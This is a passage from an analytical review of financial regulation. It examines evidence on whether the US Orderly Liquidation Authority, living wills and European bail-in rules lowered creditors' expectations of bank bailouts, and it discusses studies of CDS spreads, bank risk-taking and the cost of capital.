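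A modest fall in the chance of a rescue, from 95% to 87%, could make debt much more expensive because creditors lose money only when there is no rescue, and the chance of that rose from 5% to 13%. That is 2.6 times as high, so the formula predicts a spread 160% higher, close to the published estimate. The same eight-point fall would matter far less to creditors who initially put the chance of a rescue at 50%. The chance of no rescue would rise only from 50% to 58%, and the spread by 16%.

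### How much to trust the levels

A spread alone cannot separate the probability of a bailout from the share that creditors would lose without one. A bank whose creditors expect to lose 60% with no chance of a rescue pays the same spread as one whose creditors expect to lose everything but see a 40% chance of a rescue. The model therefore has to assume how much creditors would lose without a bailout, and that loss is hard to estimate because giant banks rarely fail without one.

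Berndt and colleagues said in 2019 that they could not estimate the bailout probability both before and after the crisis, so they assumed a value for the later period and estimated the earlier one. The last column, which I calculated from their estimates, shows how much the chance of no rescue rose.

| Assumed bailout probability after the crisis | Estimated bailout probability before the crisis | Increase in the chance of no rescue |
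|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 2.1 times |
| 20% | 63% | 2.2 times |
| 10% | 56% | 2.0 times |
| 0% | 49% | 2.0 times |

The levels vary a lot with the assumption, but the chance of no rescue increases about twofold in every row. *Still Too Big to Fail?* (Duffie, 2020) reported that the probability of a rescue fell from 65% to about 20%, which would mean that creditors had mostly stopped expecting one. In the published paper, five years later, creditors still expected a rescue almost nine times out of ten. Yet the chance of no rescue rises by a factor of 2.3 on the 2020 figures and 2.6 on the published ones. I would put much more weight on this ratio than on the levels.

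The 2019 version also assumes that a bailout restores the bonds to their full value and gives all of the shares to the government, leaving the old shareholders nothing. If shareholders expected to keep something, share prices would be a less reliable guide to the value of the bank's assets. Another assumption is that the premium for bearing default risk changes at big banks only in proportion to its change at other companies. If investors became especially nervous about banks after 2008, some of that nervousness would appear in the model's estimates as a belief that rescues were less likely.

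### Are banks riskier than they look?

The main rival explanation is that creditors charge more because the banks are more likely to fail. Natasha Sarin and Lawrence Summers argued in 2016 that market measures of risk, such as share-price volatility, gave little evidence that the largest banks had become much safer, despite their higher capital ratios. They suggested that one reason was a fall in the value of the banks' expected future profits, which help a bank survive losses but are barely reflected in regulatory capital.

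This is a serious problem for the trade group's argument, because the group takes the rise in capital as proof that default has become less likely. It is less serious for Berndt and colleagues, because they measure insolvency risk using market prices. If shareholders think a bank has become fragile, its distance to default shrinks, and the model attributes the higher spread to insolvency risk. The rival explanation holds only if creditors worry about some danger that share and option prices don't reflect.

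Falasconi (2026), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, measures the risk of default in another way. His data cover 48 US banks from 2000 to 2024, a period that includes the bank failures of 2023. He uses put options, which give the holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price. He assumes that a bank's share price stays above some floor until the bank defaults, and then drops to zero. A put with a selling price below that floor therefore pays out only in a default. If the right to sell at $5 costs 10 cents, investors are treating the chance of default as about 2%.

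He then divides the CDS spread by this probability to get the loss that creditors expect if the bank defaults, after allowing for a possible rescue. With a 2% chance of default and a spread of 40 basis points, for example, they expect to lose 20% of their money. The average expected loss rose from about 11% in 2000–2007 to about 21% in 2010–2019. G-SIBs accounted for most of the increase. Their creditors expected smaller losses than other banks' creditors before the crisis and larger ones after 2010, as we would expect if belief in bailouts mattered mainly for the biggest banks.

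Expected losses could also have risen because banks' assets got worse, so Falasconi built a model of the economy in which banks choose how much to borrow. In the model, worse assets raise both spreads and the probability of default. If creditors instead stop expecting a bailout, banks lose a subsidy and borrow less, so spreads rise while the probability of default falls. After 2010, default probabilities returned to about their pre-crisis level but spreads stayed high, which in the model points to weaker expectations of a bailout.

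He estimates that average spreads at large banks rose by 34 basis points between the years before 2008 and the years after 2010. Lower bailout expectations added 28 basis points and weaker fundamentals, such as lower-quality assets, added 18, while tighter capital requirements reduced spreads by 12. If bailout expectations had not changed, spreads would have risen by only 6 basis points.

Falasconi's estimated bailout probability is about 94% before 2008. It drops around Lehman's collapse, then falls to 75% as the reforms were announced in the third quarter of 2009 and enacted in July 2010. It stays there through 2013 and then partly recovers, to around 85%. That is close to the 87% in the published paper by Berndt and colleagues, which is somewhat reassuring. But both approaches use stock market data to estimate default risk and attribute much of what is left in credit spreads to bailouts,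 so they could both be wrong for the same reason. Falasconi's paper is also a job market paper, the main research a new economist presents to potential employers, and its exact split depends on how well his model describes banks.

Falasconi's data also suggest that expectations of support can rise again. During the COVID-19 crisis, banks' default probabilities jumped but their CDS spreads rose only modestly, as if creditors had temporarily become more confident of support. The Financial Stability Board, the international body that publishes the G-SIB list, was cautiously positive in its 2021 evaluation of too-big-to-fail reforms. It found that measures of the risk-taking that expected rescues encourage had improved, but that gaps in the reforms remained.

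### What rating agencies and investors said

Credit ratings show expectations of bailouts more directly than bond prices do. Rating agencies often rate a bank higher than it would deserve alone because they expect government support, and they call the difference "uplift". GAO reports that after July 2010 two of the three big agencies, Fitch and Moody's, stopped assuming support for several large regional banking groups and assumed less of it for the eight largest. Both cited the new resolution power and the government's reduced willingness to help.

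In November 2013 Moody's removed the remaining uplift from the parent companies' ratings at those eight groups, mainly because of the FDIC's progress on single point of entry. It kept the uplift for the subsidiaries' senior debt because it still thought the disorderly failure of a big bank subsidiary could spread. Standard & Poor's and Fitch removed their uplift for the parent companies in 2015.

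Ratings have some direct effect on banks. Several of the largest told investors that a downgrade could force them to post between $1 billion and $4 billion of extra collateral. But the large investors GAO spoke to said they relied mainly on their own analysis, so ratings are better evidence of what informed observers believed than of what moved prices.

GAO interviewed ten investment firms, including three asset managers with more than $1 trillion each. These investors generally said that progress on the OLA and stricter standards for the largest banks were among the most important influences on their expectations of support. Many thought living wills mattered less. Several found the FDIC's process credible for a single large failure, but two doubted it could handle multiple failures at once.

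The firms generally said that their views on government support did not affect their investment decisions, and some thought future support was too uncertain to take into account. Ten firms are a small and unrepresentative sample, and a price can reflect beliefs that most investors ignore. But if this attitude was common, part of the change that economists attribute to bailout beliefs may have another cause.

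### How much of the change the OLA caused

None of these studies isolates the effect of the OLA. Acharya and colleagues came closest to asking the right question in their event study and found no effect, but the study covered all of Dodd-Frank and ended before the FDIC had explained its plan. Falasconi separates lower bailout expectations from tighter capital rules, but not the OLA from other possible causes of those lower expectations.

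Higher capital is the easiest alternative explanation to address. The six largest US banks had an average core capital ratio of 12.1% at the end of 2013, when the international minimum was 4.5%. More capital makes insolvency less likely, so it should lower spreads. It can't easily explain why creditors charge more at the same distance to default.

The effect of loss-absorbing debt is harder to separate from that of the OLA. US regulators did not finish their rule requiring such debt until 2016, too late to explain the higher spreads of the early 2010s, but investors knew that something like it was coming. The debt makes use of the OLA more believable, but it also spreads a given loss over more bonds, which reduces what each bondholder would lose. Living wills might also make a resolution more believable, by giving officials a better idea of how to carry one out. If both reforms work mainly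 by making people take resolution seriously, there may be no separate "OLA effect" to find, because the power and the preparations for using it would each do little alone.

Before the OLA existed, Lehman's collapse had already shown creditors that the government might let them lose money. Duffie credits both the decision not to rescue Lehman and the later development of bail-in, which covers a failing bank's losses by writing down its debt or converting it into shares, with lowering bailout expectations. In Falasconi's estimates, the probability of a bailout also starts to fall around Lehman's collapse. But within weeks the government was rescuing almost everyone else, and Hett and Schmidt find that bailout expectations peaked after those rescues. So it isn't obvious what creditors concluded from the autumn of 2008.

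My best guess is that the OLA lowered bailout expectations somewhat, and that the FDIC's work on how to use it mattered more than the vote in Congress. Moody's removed the last of its ratings uplift from the parent companies more than three years after the law passed, once it saw a workable procedure. In Berndt and colleagues' model, the chance of no rescue also rose for years rather than all at once. Falasconi's estimates fit this less well, since most of the decline he finds had happened by July 2010, when the law passed.

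Even if creditors now expect to take losses, they might expect to take them in an ordinary bankruptcy rather than in a bail-in. In Berndt and colleagues' 2019 model, the two have similar effects on shares and senior bonds, so the prices used in the study cannot show which one creditors expect. Berndt and colleagues noted that distinguishing them would require prices both for bonds that would be bailed in and for senior bonds that would not.

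A similar test could compare a parent company's bonds with those of its bank subsidiary, because single point of entry is meant to protect the subsidiary's creditors. If the parent's bond yields rose relative to the subsidiary's as the FDIC developed the plan, that would be better evidence of the OLA's effect than a general rise in big banks' funding costs. The loss-absorbing debt requirement would still complicate the comparison, because it changed how much debt the parents issued.

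## Risk-taking and structure of US banks after 2010

Congress created the OLA to make big banks take less risk, and making their borrowing more expensive was only one way to do that. Magdalena Ignatowski and Josef Korte, economists at Goethe University Frankfurt, looked directly for the change in behaviour. They found that the banks most exposed to the new power became safer after 2010, except for the very largest, which were the ones Congress had in mind. Dodd-Frank also gave large firms regularly scheduled duties, most importantly the living will. The banks' responses to these duties are much easier to observe, but it is less clear how much safer they made the banks.

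### Which banks the OLA affected

The FDIC could already close insured banks before 2010, so the OLA changed little for a company that owned only an insured bank, but it changed a lot for a company like Goldman Sachs. *Wishful Thinking or Effective Threat?* (Ignatowski and Korte, 2014) reports that the FDIC's older procedure applied to only about 10.9% of the Goldman Sachs group on 30 June 2010. By the end of the next quarter, the FDIC could in principle take over the whole group.

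The economists used this difference to sort banks. For each holding company, they calculated the share of assets held outside insured banks, which the older procedure did not cover. They counted a bank as affected if its parent's share was more than 30%. The control group was banks whose parents had a share of less than 10%, plus independent banks with no parent. They excluded the banks in between. Affected banks made up only about 3% of the observations.

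Most of the tests concern insured banks inside affected groups. The FDIC could always have closed these banks, and only their parents' position changed. Ignatowski and Korte studied the subsidiaries because insured banks resemble each other more closely than whole groups do. A group with a big securities business, for example, is hard to compare with a small-town lender. They also repeated the main tests on whole holding companies.

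The study compared July 2007 to June 2009 with July 2010 to June 2012. It dropped the year in between because the Obama administration published its proposal in June 2009, and banks might already have been reacting to it.

Their main measure of risk was the z-score, which shows how far a bank's returns would have to fall to wipe out its capital:

**z-score = (return on assets + capital ratio) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets**

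Suppose a bank earns 1% on its assets, its capital equals 9% of them, and its return has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Its z-score is 20, because its return would have to fall by 20 standard deviations to wipe out its capital. A higher score means a safer bank. The economists also looked at risk-weighted assets, a regulatory measure that counts a risky loan for more than a government bond, and how much the share prices of listed holding companies moved from week to week.

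### What changed at the affected banks

Both groups became safer after the crisis, but the affected banks improved more, going from slightly riskier than the control group to safer. Ignatowski and Korte estimate that the OLA raised affected banks' z-scores by 0.53 relative to the control group, after allowing for differences such as size, profitability and funding.

They describe the improvement at affected banks as "more than 7%", but this seems to understate their result. They measured the z-score in natural logarithms, so an increase of 0.53 means a z-score about 70% higher than it would otherwise have been. Banks rarely raise their capital ratios by nearly that much in two years, so most of the improvement probably came from steadier earnings. That is a reason for caution, because almost any bank's earnings would look steadier in 2011 than in 2008. Comparing the two groups of banks removes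 this problem only if the crisis disturbed both groups' earnings about equally.

The evidence from risk-weighted assets is weaker. As a share of total assets, they fell by 2.3 percentage points relative to the control group, from an average of roughly 68%, but this result appears only after the statistical adjustments. In the raw data, the ratio fell by 5.5 points at affected banks and 5.1 at the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence from share prices is clearer. Their typical weekly movement fell from 8.6% to 4.0% at affected holding companies, and only from 8.6% to 8.0% at the rest.

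Relative to the control group, the affected banks also moved about 5.6% of their securities portfolios into low-risk securities, such as the debt of US government agencies, and cut the share in riskier ones by 3.4 percentage points. They relied more on deposits and less on trading and fee income. Their lending for commercial property and construction fell by about one percentage point as a share of total loans, though the evidence for this is weaker.

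The economists used 1.6 million mortgage applications from 2009 and 2011 to test whether individual lending decisions changed. Relative to the control group, affected banks' new loans shrank by 0.06 times the borrower's annual income, or about $3,600 for a household earning $60,000. This is a small change, since the average loan was 2.26 times income. For loans that banks kept on their own books, where they carry the risk themselves, the drop was even smaller and only weakly significant.

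Approval rates changed more. The chance that an affected bank approved an application fell by about 7 percentage points relative to the control group, against an average approval rate of 78%. It fell by 7.6 points for loans of more than three times the applicant's income and by 5.3 points for loans smaller than the applicant's income. Ignatowski and Korte read this as a shift away from risky borrowers. But the margins of error are large enough that the difference between the two figures may be due to chance, in which case affected banks lent less to everybody. The number of applications did not change significantly, so a fall in demand is an unlikely explanation.

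### The exception for the largest banks

Ignatowski and Korte then looked separately at banks belonging to the eight US G-SIBs. Sorting these into affected and unaffected banks would have left out too many of them, so the economists compared them by the share of their parent's assets that lay outside the older procedure. Banks whose parents had a larger share became riskier relative to the others after the OLA. For every additional ten percentage points, a bank's z-score was about a third lower than it would otherwise have been, and its risk-weighted assets were 3.3 points higher. The results for all banks with more than $50 billion in assets were in the same direction, but weak.

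Ignatowski and Korte's explanation, which draws on a 2013 model by Robert DeYoung and colleagues, is that these banks did not believe the threat, because officials would still prefer a rescue to the disruption of closing a giant bank. They add that because the OLA was the main reform of resolution law after the crisis, the biggest banks could assume that nothing tougher would follow soon, and may have felt free to take more risk.

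The evidence that the OLA made the largest banks riskier is weak. The G-SIB test uses 363 quarterly observations, compared with about 52,000 in the main test, and its banks belong to only eight parent companies. The safer conclusion is that there is no sign that the OLA restrained them.

The study also covers too early a period to show whether large banks became more careful later. Its data end in June 2012, a year and a half before the FDIC published its single-point-of-entry plan for comment, and creditors' bailout expectations seem to have kept falling for some years after that. The study therefore tested the threat when large banks had the least reason to believe it.

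If the biggest banks were an exception and ignored the OLA, it is odd that affected lenders became pickier in the mortgage data, which big banks dominate. Large lenders handle most US mortgages, so the average application in the data went to a bank with $497 billion in assets. The economists tested for the exception only in the bank-level accounts.

### Was it the OLA?

Most US holding companies are far too small to threaten the financial system, so officials would have no grounds for using the OLA on them. Esteban Prieto, an economist at Germany's central bank, made this point in his discussion of *Wishful Thinking or Effective Threat?*. He doubted that such companies would change their behaviour just because the government might one day decide otherwise. The average holding company in the study had $4.7 billion in assets.

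This is a serious problem because the effect appears across a sample with many banks on which officials would never use the Orderly Liquidation Authority, but disappears among the banks for which Congress wrote it. The threat could plausibly work best on mid-sized firms, which are large enough for the FDIC to take over and small enough that it would be willing to, but the study does not test this separately.

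Prieto's other main worry was the rest of Dodd-Frank, which also changed bank capital rules and the regulation of derivatives, hedge funds and some insurers. Its Volcker Rule restricted banks' trading for their own profit. Many of these rules fall most heavily on groups with large businesses outside insured banking, the same groups that the study counts as affected. Ignatowski and Korte argue that most of the rules took effect later or did not depend on the share of a group's assets outside insured banking. They concede that they measure the whole change of regime, including any extra attention from regulators, and not just the text of the law.

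They also ran a series of checks. The right-hand column below converts their estimates from logarithms.

| Test by Ignatowski and Korte | Effect on log z-score | Approximate effect on z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.530 | +70% |
| Leave out banks that failed | 0.508 | +66% |
| Leave out banks that disappeared for any reason | 0.578 | +78% |
| Match banks that were equally risky beforehand | 0.487 | +63% |
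| Allow for trading assets, as a stand-in for the Volcker Rule | 0.512 | +67% |
| Leave out groups in the 2009 stress tests | 0.336 | +40% |
| Pretend that the OLA arrived two to three years earlier | 0.013 | +1% |

The last row shows that affected banks did not deteriorate more than the control group between 2005–2007 and 2007–2009, which they should have done if the crisis had simply hit them harder. Matching banks on their earlier risk also helps with another of Prieto's objections, that Dodd-Frank was a response to risky banks, so a bank's exposure to the law might depend on how much risk it had already taken.

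The stress-test row gives weaker support for an effect of the OLA. In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested whether the biggest banking groups could survive a deeper recession, and made some of them raise capital. Leaving out those groups removes only 217 of 52,128 observations, yet it cuts the estimated effect by more than a third, so their banks must have improved a lot. They could have done so even if the OLA had no effect on them, because the stress tests gave them a separate reason to become safer.

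Prieto also pointed out that much happened in the year the study skips, and that the housing crash hit some states far harder than others. The main tests adjust for nationwide shocks in each quarter but not for regional ones, so an affected bank in a state that recovered early would look as though it had responded to the law. He still thought the paper careful and interesting, which seems fair. It shows fairly convincingly that exposed banks became safer after 2010, though it is much less clear how much of this the OLA caused.

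In a column for the economics website VoxEU, Ignatowski and Korte concluded that the largest banks might need additional measures to make them easier to wind down or to limit their risks beforehand. Dodd-Frank already contained one such measure.

### How living wills work

A living will has to work under ordinary bankruptcy law, without using the Orderly Liquidation Authority (OLA). Dodd-Frank originally required one each year from every bank holding company with more than $50 billion in assets, and Congress raised the threshold for banks to $250 billion in 2018. The duty also covers other financial firms that the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of federal regulators, designates as systemically important (*Resolving “Too Big to Fail”*, Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, 2018).

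The Federal Reserve and the FDIC judge each plan, and banks must publish a substantial part of it. If both agencies decide that a plan is not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy, they send the bank a letter that lists the plan's deficiencies and sets a deadline. In such a letter, the Federal Reserve (2016) warned Wells Fargo that if it missed the deadline, the agencies could impose tougher capital, leverage or liquidity requirements, or restrict the growth, activities or operations of any part of the group. The agencies can also force a bank to change its organizational structure (Liberty Street Economics).

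In April 2016 the agencies showed that they were willing to reject resolution plans. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) records that they rejected those of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. These five banks had until 1 October to fix their plans. ABA Banking Journal reported that Goldman Sachs's and Morgan Stanley's plans were each found not credible by only one of the two agencies, so neither bank faced a formal deadline. Citigroup was the only G-SIB whose plan neither agency rejected, though it also had issues to address.

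Investors barely reacted. Zach Fox, a reporter at SNL Financial, found that many expected the banks to do what the regulators wanted. They were mostly right, as the Federal Reserve (2016) announced in December that four of the five banks had fixed their plans.

HousingWire reported that Wells Fargo had fixed its deficiency in governance but not those in "legal entity rationalization" and "shared services". The first means organizing subsidiaries so that they could be separated or sold in a crisis, and the second means keeping services that several subsidiaries depend on, such as computer systems, running. Wells Fargo's plans at the time also would have put different parts of the group through separate proceedings, whereas other large banks planned for only the parent company to fail.

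The agencies banned Wells Fargo from setting up international bank entities or buying any non-bank subsidiary, and gave it until 31 March 2017 to submit a revised plan. On 24 April the Federal Reserve (2017) announced that the bank had fixed the remaining problems, and the agencies lifted the ban, which had lasted a little over four months.

### What living wills did to the cost of capital

The regulators' verdicts show that banks improved their plans, but not that anyone expected the plans to work. If living wills made rescues less likely, the banks that had to file them should have found it more expensive to raise money. Nicola Cetorelli of the New York Fed and James Traina of the University of Chicago estimate in *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”* (2018) that the requirement raised banks' annual cost of capital by 22 basis points, or about a tenth of their total funding costs.

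The cost of capital is the average return that a bank has to offer everyone who funds it, including shareholders, bondholders and depositors. A bank's accounts show the interest it pays, but the return that shareholders require has to be estimated. Cetorelli and Traina inferred it from share prices and analysts' profit forecasts. In the simplest case, if analysts expect a share to earn $10 a year for ever and it costs $100, investors require a 10% return. If the price drops to $80 and the forecasts stay the same, they require 12.5%.

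They followed 159 listed banks from 2009 to 2016. Twenty-three of them had to file living wills, the largest in July 2012, the next group in July 2013 and the rest by December 2013. For each of the 23, they built a "synthetic" bank, a mixture of banks that did not have to file, weighted so that its cost of capital closely followed the real bank's in earlier years. They took any gap between the two that opened after the first filing as the effect of the rule.

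The gap grew over time. Most of it came from shareholders, whose required return rose by about 80 basis points. Depositors demanded nothing extra, which makes sense because insurance already protected most of them, and the lack of any effect there is a useful check on the method. The estimate for bonds and other borrowing was small and imprecise. Banks that looked more dangerous to the financial system in 2011 saw larger increases. Across all 23 the extra cost came to about $42 billion a year, and Citigroup's share was the biggest at $14 billion. (The text of the staff report gives the $14 billion to Wells Fargo, but its bank-by-bank figures and the later blog post give it to Citigroup.)

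Cetorelli and Traina consider 22 basis points a minimum, because living wills should also make banks safer, which would hide part of the effect.

That argument works only if living wills caused the gap, and there are reasons to doubt that they did. No bank the size of JPMorgan was exempt, so no mixture of exempt banks could closely resemble it. The average filing bank had a stock market value of $41 billion, compared with $9 billion for the mixture of exempt banks it was matched with. The biggest banks also faced new stress tests, capital rules and liquidity rules in these years. The staggered filing dates help a little to separate the effect of living wills from that of the other rules, but all three dates fell within eighteen months and the biggest banks filed first.

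It is also puzzling that shareholders seem to have reacted while creditors hardly did. Governments rescue banks mainly to protect creditors, so creditors should have reacted most. Shareholders also benefit when a rescue keeps a bank alive, as many rescues did in 2008. But bank shares can also be cheap relative to profit forecasts because analysts are too optimistic, or because investors fear lawsuits and new regulation, and either would appear as a higher cost of capital under this method.

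One pattern does support their interpretation, and it comes from setting their estimates beside the regulators' verdicts.

| Bank | Verdict on its plan in April 2016 | Estimated rise in cost of capital (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | Neither agency failed it | 76 |
| Goldman Sachs | One agency failed it | 51 |
| Morgan Stanley | One agency failed it | 32 |
| Bank of America | Both failed it | 43 |
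| JPMorgan Chase | Both failed it | 27 |
| Wells Fargo | Both failed it, sanctions followed | 9 |
| State Street | Both failed it | 3 |
| Bank of New York Mellon | Both failed it | 1 |

If a workable plan makes a rescue less likely, investors should demand higher returns from the banks with better plans. The average rise is 53 basis points for the three banks that avoided a joint rejection and 17 for the other five. This fits the prediction, but with only eight banks it could easily be a coincidence, and State Street and Bank of New York Mellon, which mostly hold securities for clients, are unlike the rest.

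Cetorelli and Traina also found that the filing banks' leverage fell by about 1.5% relative to their synthetic twins by the end of the period. These banks had been funding about 89% of their assets with debt and deposits, so their equity rose from about 11% of assets to a little over 12%. They report that the banks seem to have cut their number of subsidiaries as well. Stricter capital rules would have had the same effect on leverage, but having fewer subsidiaries is close to what regulators were asking for in the living-will reviews.

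### How GE Capital left the regime

A firm can also respond to a recurring duty by restructuring so that the duty no longer applies. GE Capital, the finance arm of the industrial company General Electric, was one of the largest lenders in the United States. In July 2013 the Financial Stability Oversight Council designated it systemically important, which meant stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve and a duty to file living wills. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business. By June 2016 GE Capital had shed more than half its assets, relied much less on short-term borrowing and no longer owned a US bank, and the council withdrew the designation.

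General Electric's response was clear, but the designation, which made an already unattractive business less attractive, was only one reason for it. The company said that a large lender without a large deposit base could no longer earn an acceptable return. Many of its shareholders had also wanted it to concentrate on its industrial businesses since the crisis, when GE Capital had needed federal guarantees for its debt.

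Some of the risk moved to the lenders that bought GE Capital's loans. One of the biggest buyers was Wells Fargo, which was far more systemically important than GE Capital had ever been.

Once GE Capital was no longer designated as systemically important, it did not have to write a living will, but it was still subject to the Orderly Liquidation Authority (OLA). The designation had visible costs every year, and the firm could tell from the council's criteria roughly what it had to do to end them. No firm can apply to leave the OLA. It can only become so small or simple that officials would never need to use the OLA on it, and nobody will confirm that it has done so.

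### A dormant threat and a recurring duty

Regulators could enforce the living-will rules without endangering the financial system, an advantage the OLA lacks. When Wells Fargo missed its deadline, the agencies banned it from buying non-bank companies for a few months, and every other bank saw them carry out the threat. Nobody can be as sure that officials would be willing to take over a G-SIB. The difference matters most at the largest banks, where Ignatowski and Korte found no sign that the OLA restrained risk-taking, while the 2016 rejections of living wills got results within a year.

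Some of the contrast comes from what we can observe. Regulators announce when a bank has fixed its plan, but nobody announces it when a bank turns down a risky deal because of the OLA, so any effects of an unused power are easy to miss.

The banks also had to produce a plan that satisfied two agencies, which is a much narrower requirement than taking less risk. Large banks with good lawyers and years of practice can learn to meet it. Zhang acknowledges the argument that writing a living will makes a bank examine itself and penalises complexity. He doubts that it achieves much, because improving how a bank governs itself is very hard and the exercise is a small burden for a firm that repeats it. He also notes that Silicon Valley Bank filed a plan in 2022, and that regulators set it aside when the bank collapsed in March 2023.

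A recurring duty is also easier to weaken, because it costs firms money each year and so gives them a continuing reason to lobby against it. In 2011, 14 of the 23 banks that Cetorelli and Traina studied had assets below $250 billion, the threshold Congress adopted in 2018. The OLA costs banks almost nothing until someone uses it, which may be part of why it is still law.

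## European bail-in rules and the bank rescues of March 2023

Nobody has used the OLA, so the US evidence can't show how creditors react when a government carries out a threat of this kind. The European evidence can, up to a point, because European governments made the creditors of failing banks take losses at least ten times between 2011 and 2017, while the European Union was writing such losses into law. Economists can compare how creditors reacted to the law with how they reacted to its use. Creditors responded to both, though mainly when they learned something new about how officials would treat other banks. In March 2023 Switzerland and the United States each had a procedure ready for a failing bank, but each chose to protect people whom it would have exposed to losses.

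### The EU's rules

The EU's bail-in rules are in the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive (BRRD). Finance ministers agreed on it in June 2013, the European Parliament passed it in April 2014, and it became the main law on bail-ins in 2016. The euro area also set up a Single Resolution Mechanism. It gives a central authority the power to wind down banks, with help from a fund that banks pay for.

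Shareholders lose their money first, then holders of junior bonds, then holders of senior unsecured bonds and the largest uninsured depositors. Households and small firms rank ahead of the bondholders even for deposits above the insured €100,000. Secured debt is exempt. During the 2012 to 2015 transition, a government could add public money once shareholders and junior bondholders had taken losses. Since 2016, senior bondholders have also had to take losses before a government can add public money.

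But the authorities have a lot of discretion. They can spare some creditors to keep a bank's critical functions running or to prevent serious damage to the economy, and in some cases the state can put capital into a bank before it has officially failed. Law professor Tröger (2017) predicted that the bail-in rules would not make the price of bank capital reflect risk properly.

### Creditors' reactions to laws and to losses

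Schäfer, Schnabel and Weder di Mauro (2016), in *Bail-in expectations for European banks*, tested whether creditors responded more to bail-in rules or to their use. They searched about 1,200 front pages of the *Financial Times* for news about bail-ins, then looked at the prices of credit default swaps on 64 European banks. These prices should rise when lenders stop expecting a rescue. For each event, they compared the price movement on the day of the news and the day after with the average daily movement over 80 trading days.

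The table gives the changes in basis points. The crisis countries are Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain.

| Event | Who would lose money | All banks | Banks in crisis countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amagerbanken, Denmark, February 2011 | Senior creditors and large depositors | No significant change | No significant change |
| Terms of Spain's bank rescue, July–August 2012 | Junior creditors | No significant change | No significant change |
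| SNS Reaal, Netherlands, 1 February 2013 | Shareholders and junior creditors | +12 | +26 |
| Cyprus proposes a levy on all deposits, 18 March 2013 | All depositors | +12 | +22 |
| Cyprus's final deal, 25 March 2013 | Senior creditors and large depositors | +15 | +31 |
| Ministers agree on the BRRD, 28 June 2013 | Creditors of future failures | No significant change | No significant change |
| Provisional deal on the Single Resolution Mechanism, 20 March 2014 | Creditors of future failures | +3 | Similar |
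| Banco Espírito Santo, Portugal, August 2014 | Junior creditors | No significant change | No significant change |

The bail-in in Cyprus moved prices about five times as much as the most important step in creating the Single Resolution Mechanism. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that markets respond more to actual bail-ins than to new rules.

But several of the actions hardly moved prices. Denmark imposed heavy losses on Amagerbanken's creditors, which one research firm put at 41% for senior creditors, and creditors elsewhere seem to have ignored it. Amagerbanken had only €4.5 billion in assets, and Denmark was outside the euro and acting under a national scheme, so its treatment of one small bank was weak evidence of how a big French or Italian one would be treated. In Cyprus, by contrast, the euro area's finance ministers agreed to the losses while they were negotiating the common rules.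 SNS Reaal was a Dutch case, but the Dutch finance minister had just become head of that group.

The reaction also depended on whether a government could afford a bailout. After Cyprus's final deal, swap prices rose more for banks in countries with more public debt. The average rise that day was 7 basis points, and an extra 28 percentage points of debt relative to GDP went with an extra 3. Swap prices also rose notably for Swiss and British banks, although their governments had fairly low debt. Both countries had banking systems more than four times the size of their economies, and Schäfer and colleagues suggest that investors doubted whether such banks could be saved, though the Swiss government did rescue Credit Suisse in March 2023.

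The comparison between actions and words calls for caution for two reasons. First, as with Dodd-Frank, news about the law arrived gradually, so a two-day window can miss much of its effect, and some of the reaction to Cyprus was presumably to what it revealed about the coming law. Second, a swap price can also rise because investors think a bank is more likely to fail. In March 2013 they had good reason to worry that depositors in Spain or Italy would withdraw their money after seeing what had happened in Cyprus.

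### What happened when officials were lenient

*Fluctuating bail-in expectations and effects on market discipline* (Giuliana, 2022) dealt with the second problem by comparing bonds from the same bank. A bank's secured bonds are exempt from bail-in and its junior bonds are not. Both should lose value if investors merely think the bank has become riskier, but the yield gap between them should widen if investors think a bail-in has become more likely.

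He studied 8,282 bonds from 36 banks in the six largest European economies, leaving out banks that were themselves bailed in. For each of 20 events between 2012 and 2017, he compared yields in the five trading days around the announcement with yields slightly earlier. Sixteen events were laws or what he calls standard bail-ins. In the other four, which he calls flexible, the authorities used public money and spared creditors who should have paid under the rules of the time.

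On average, the gap widened after the standard events and narrowed by almost as much after the flexible ones. It didn't change significantly on days when bank shares plunged for reasons unrelated to bail-ins, so general fear about banks probably doesn't explain the pattern.

Both effects appeared within three weeks in June 2017. On 7 June the euro area's resolution authority imposed losses on the shareholders and junior creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, and sold it to a competitor without state aid. The gap at other banks widened. On 23 June the same authority declined to act on two failing banks in the Veneto region, and Italy used public money to spare their senior creditors. The gap then narrowed by a little under half of the earlier increase. It hardly moved in July, when Monte dei Paschi di Siena, another Italian bank, was allowed state support without losses for senior creditors.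 Earlier events generally had larger effects in both directions, as expected if investors were still learning how the authorities would behave.

Giuliana disagrees with Schäfer and colleagues about the law's effect. In his data, the ministers' agreement of June 2013 caused one of the largest increases, a little smaller than the one caused by SNS Reaal. The European Parliament's vote ten months later had no detectable effect. The results probably differ partly because the swaps Schäfer and colleagues studied covered senior bonds, while Giuliana looked mostly at junior ones. Under the new rules, junior bondholders were almost certain to take losses, but senior bondholders could still hope for an exemption.

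The two studies together suggest that creditors respond to news about what officials will do, and that this news can come from either the passage of a law or its use. Creditors learned more from the ministers' agreement than from the parliamentary vote, which they had mostly expected. A law's passage can surprise creditors only once or twice, but they can revise their expectations each time a bank fails. If officials are lenient in a later failure, they can undo some of the effect of earlier losses on those expectations.

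Giuliana also asked whether banks behaved differently afterwards. He compared banks whose bonds had reacted strongly to each event with banks whose bonds had reacted less, over the following six months. He estimates that the events together raised banks' equity by about 1.1% of assets, from an average of 5.7%. The banks also kept more of their profits and moved somewhat towards safer assets. Bond yields became more sensitive to a bank's risk of default, especially at banks that had received the most government support. Tröger had predicted roughly the opposite in the year the sample ends.

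Funding became more expensive overall because the higher returns shareholders demanded outweighed a fall in the cost of debt. Cetorelli and Traina found a similar split between shareholders and creditors in their study of US living wills. One possible reason the cost of debt fell, even though creditors expected less help, is that the banks had become safer. As in most of these studies, banks that reacted strongly may have differed from the others in ways that would have changed their behaviour anyway.

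### Resolution powers in a general panic

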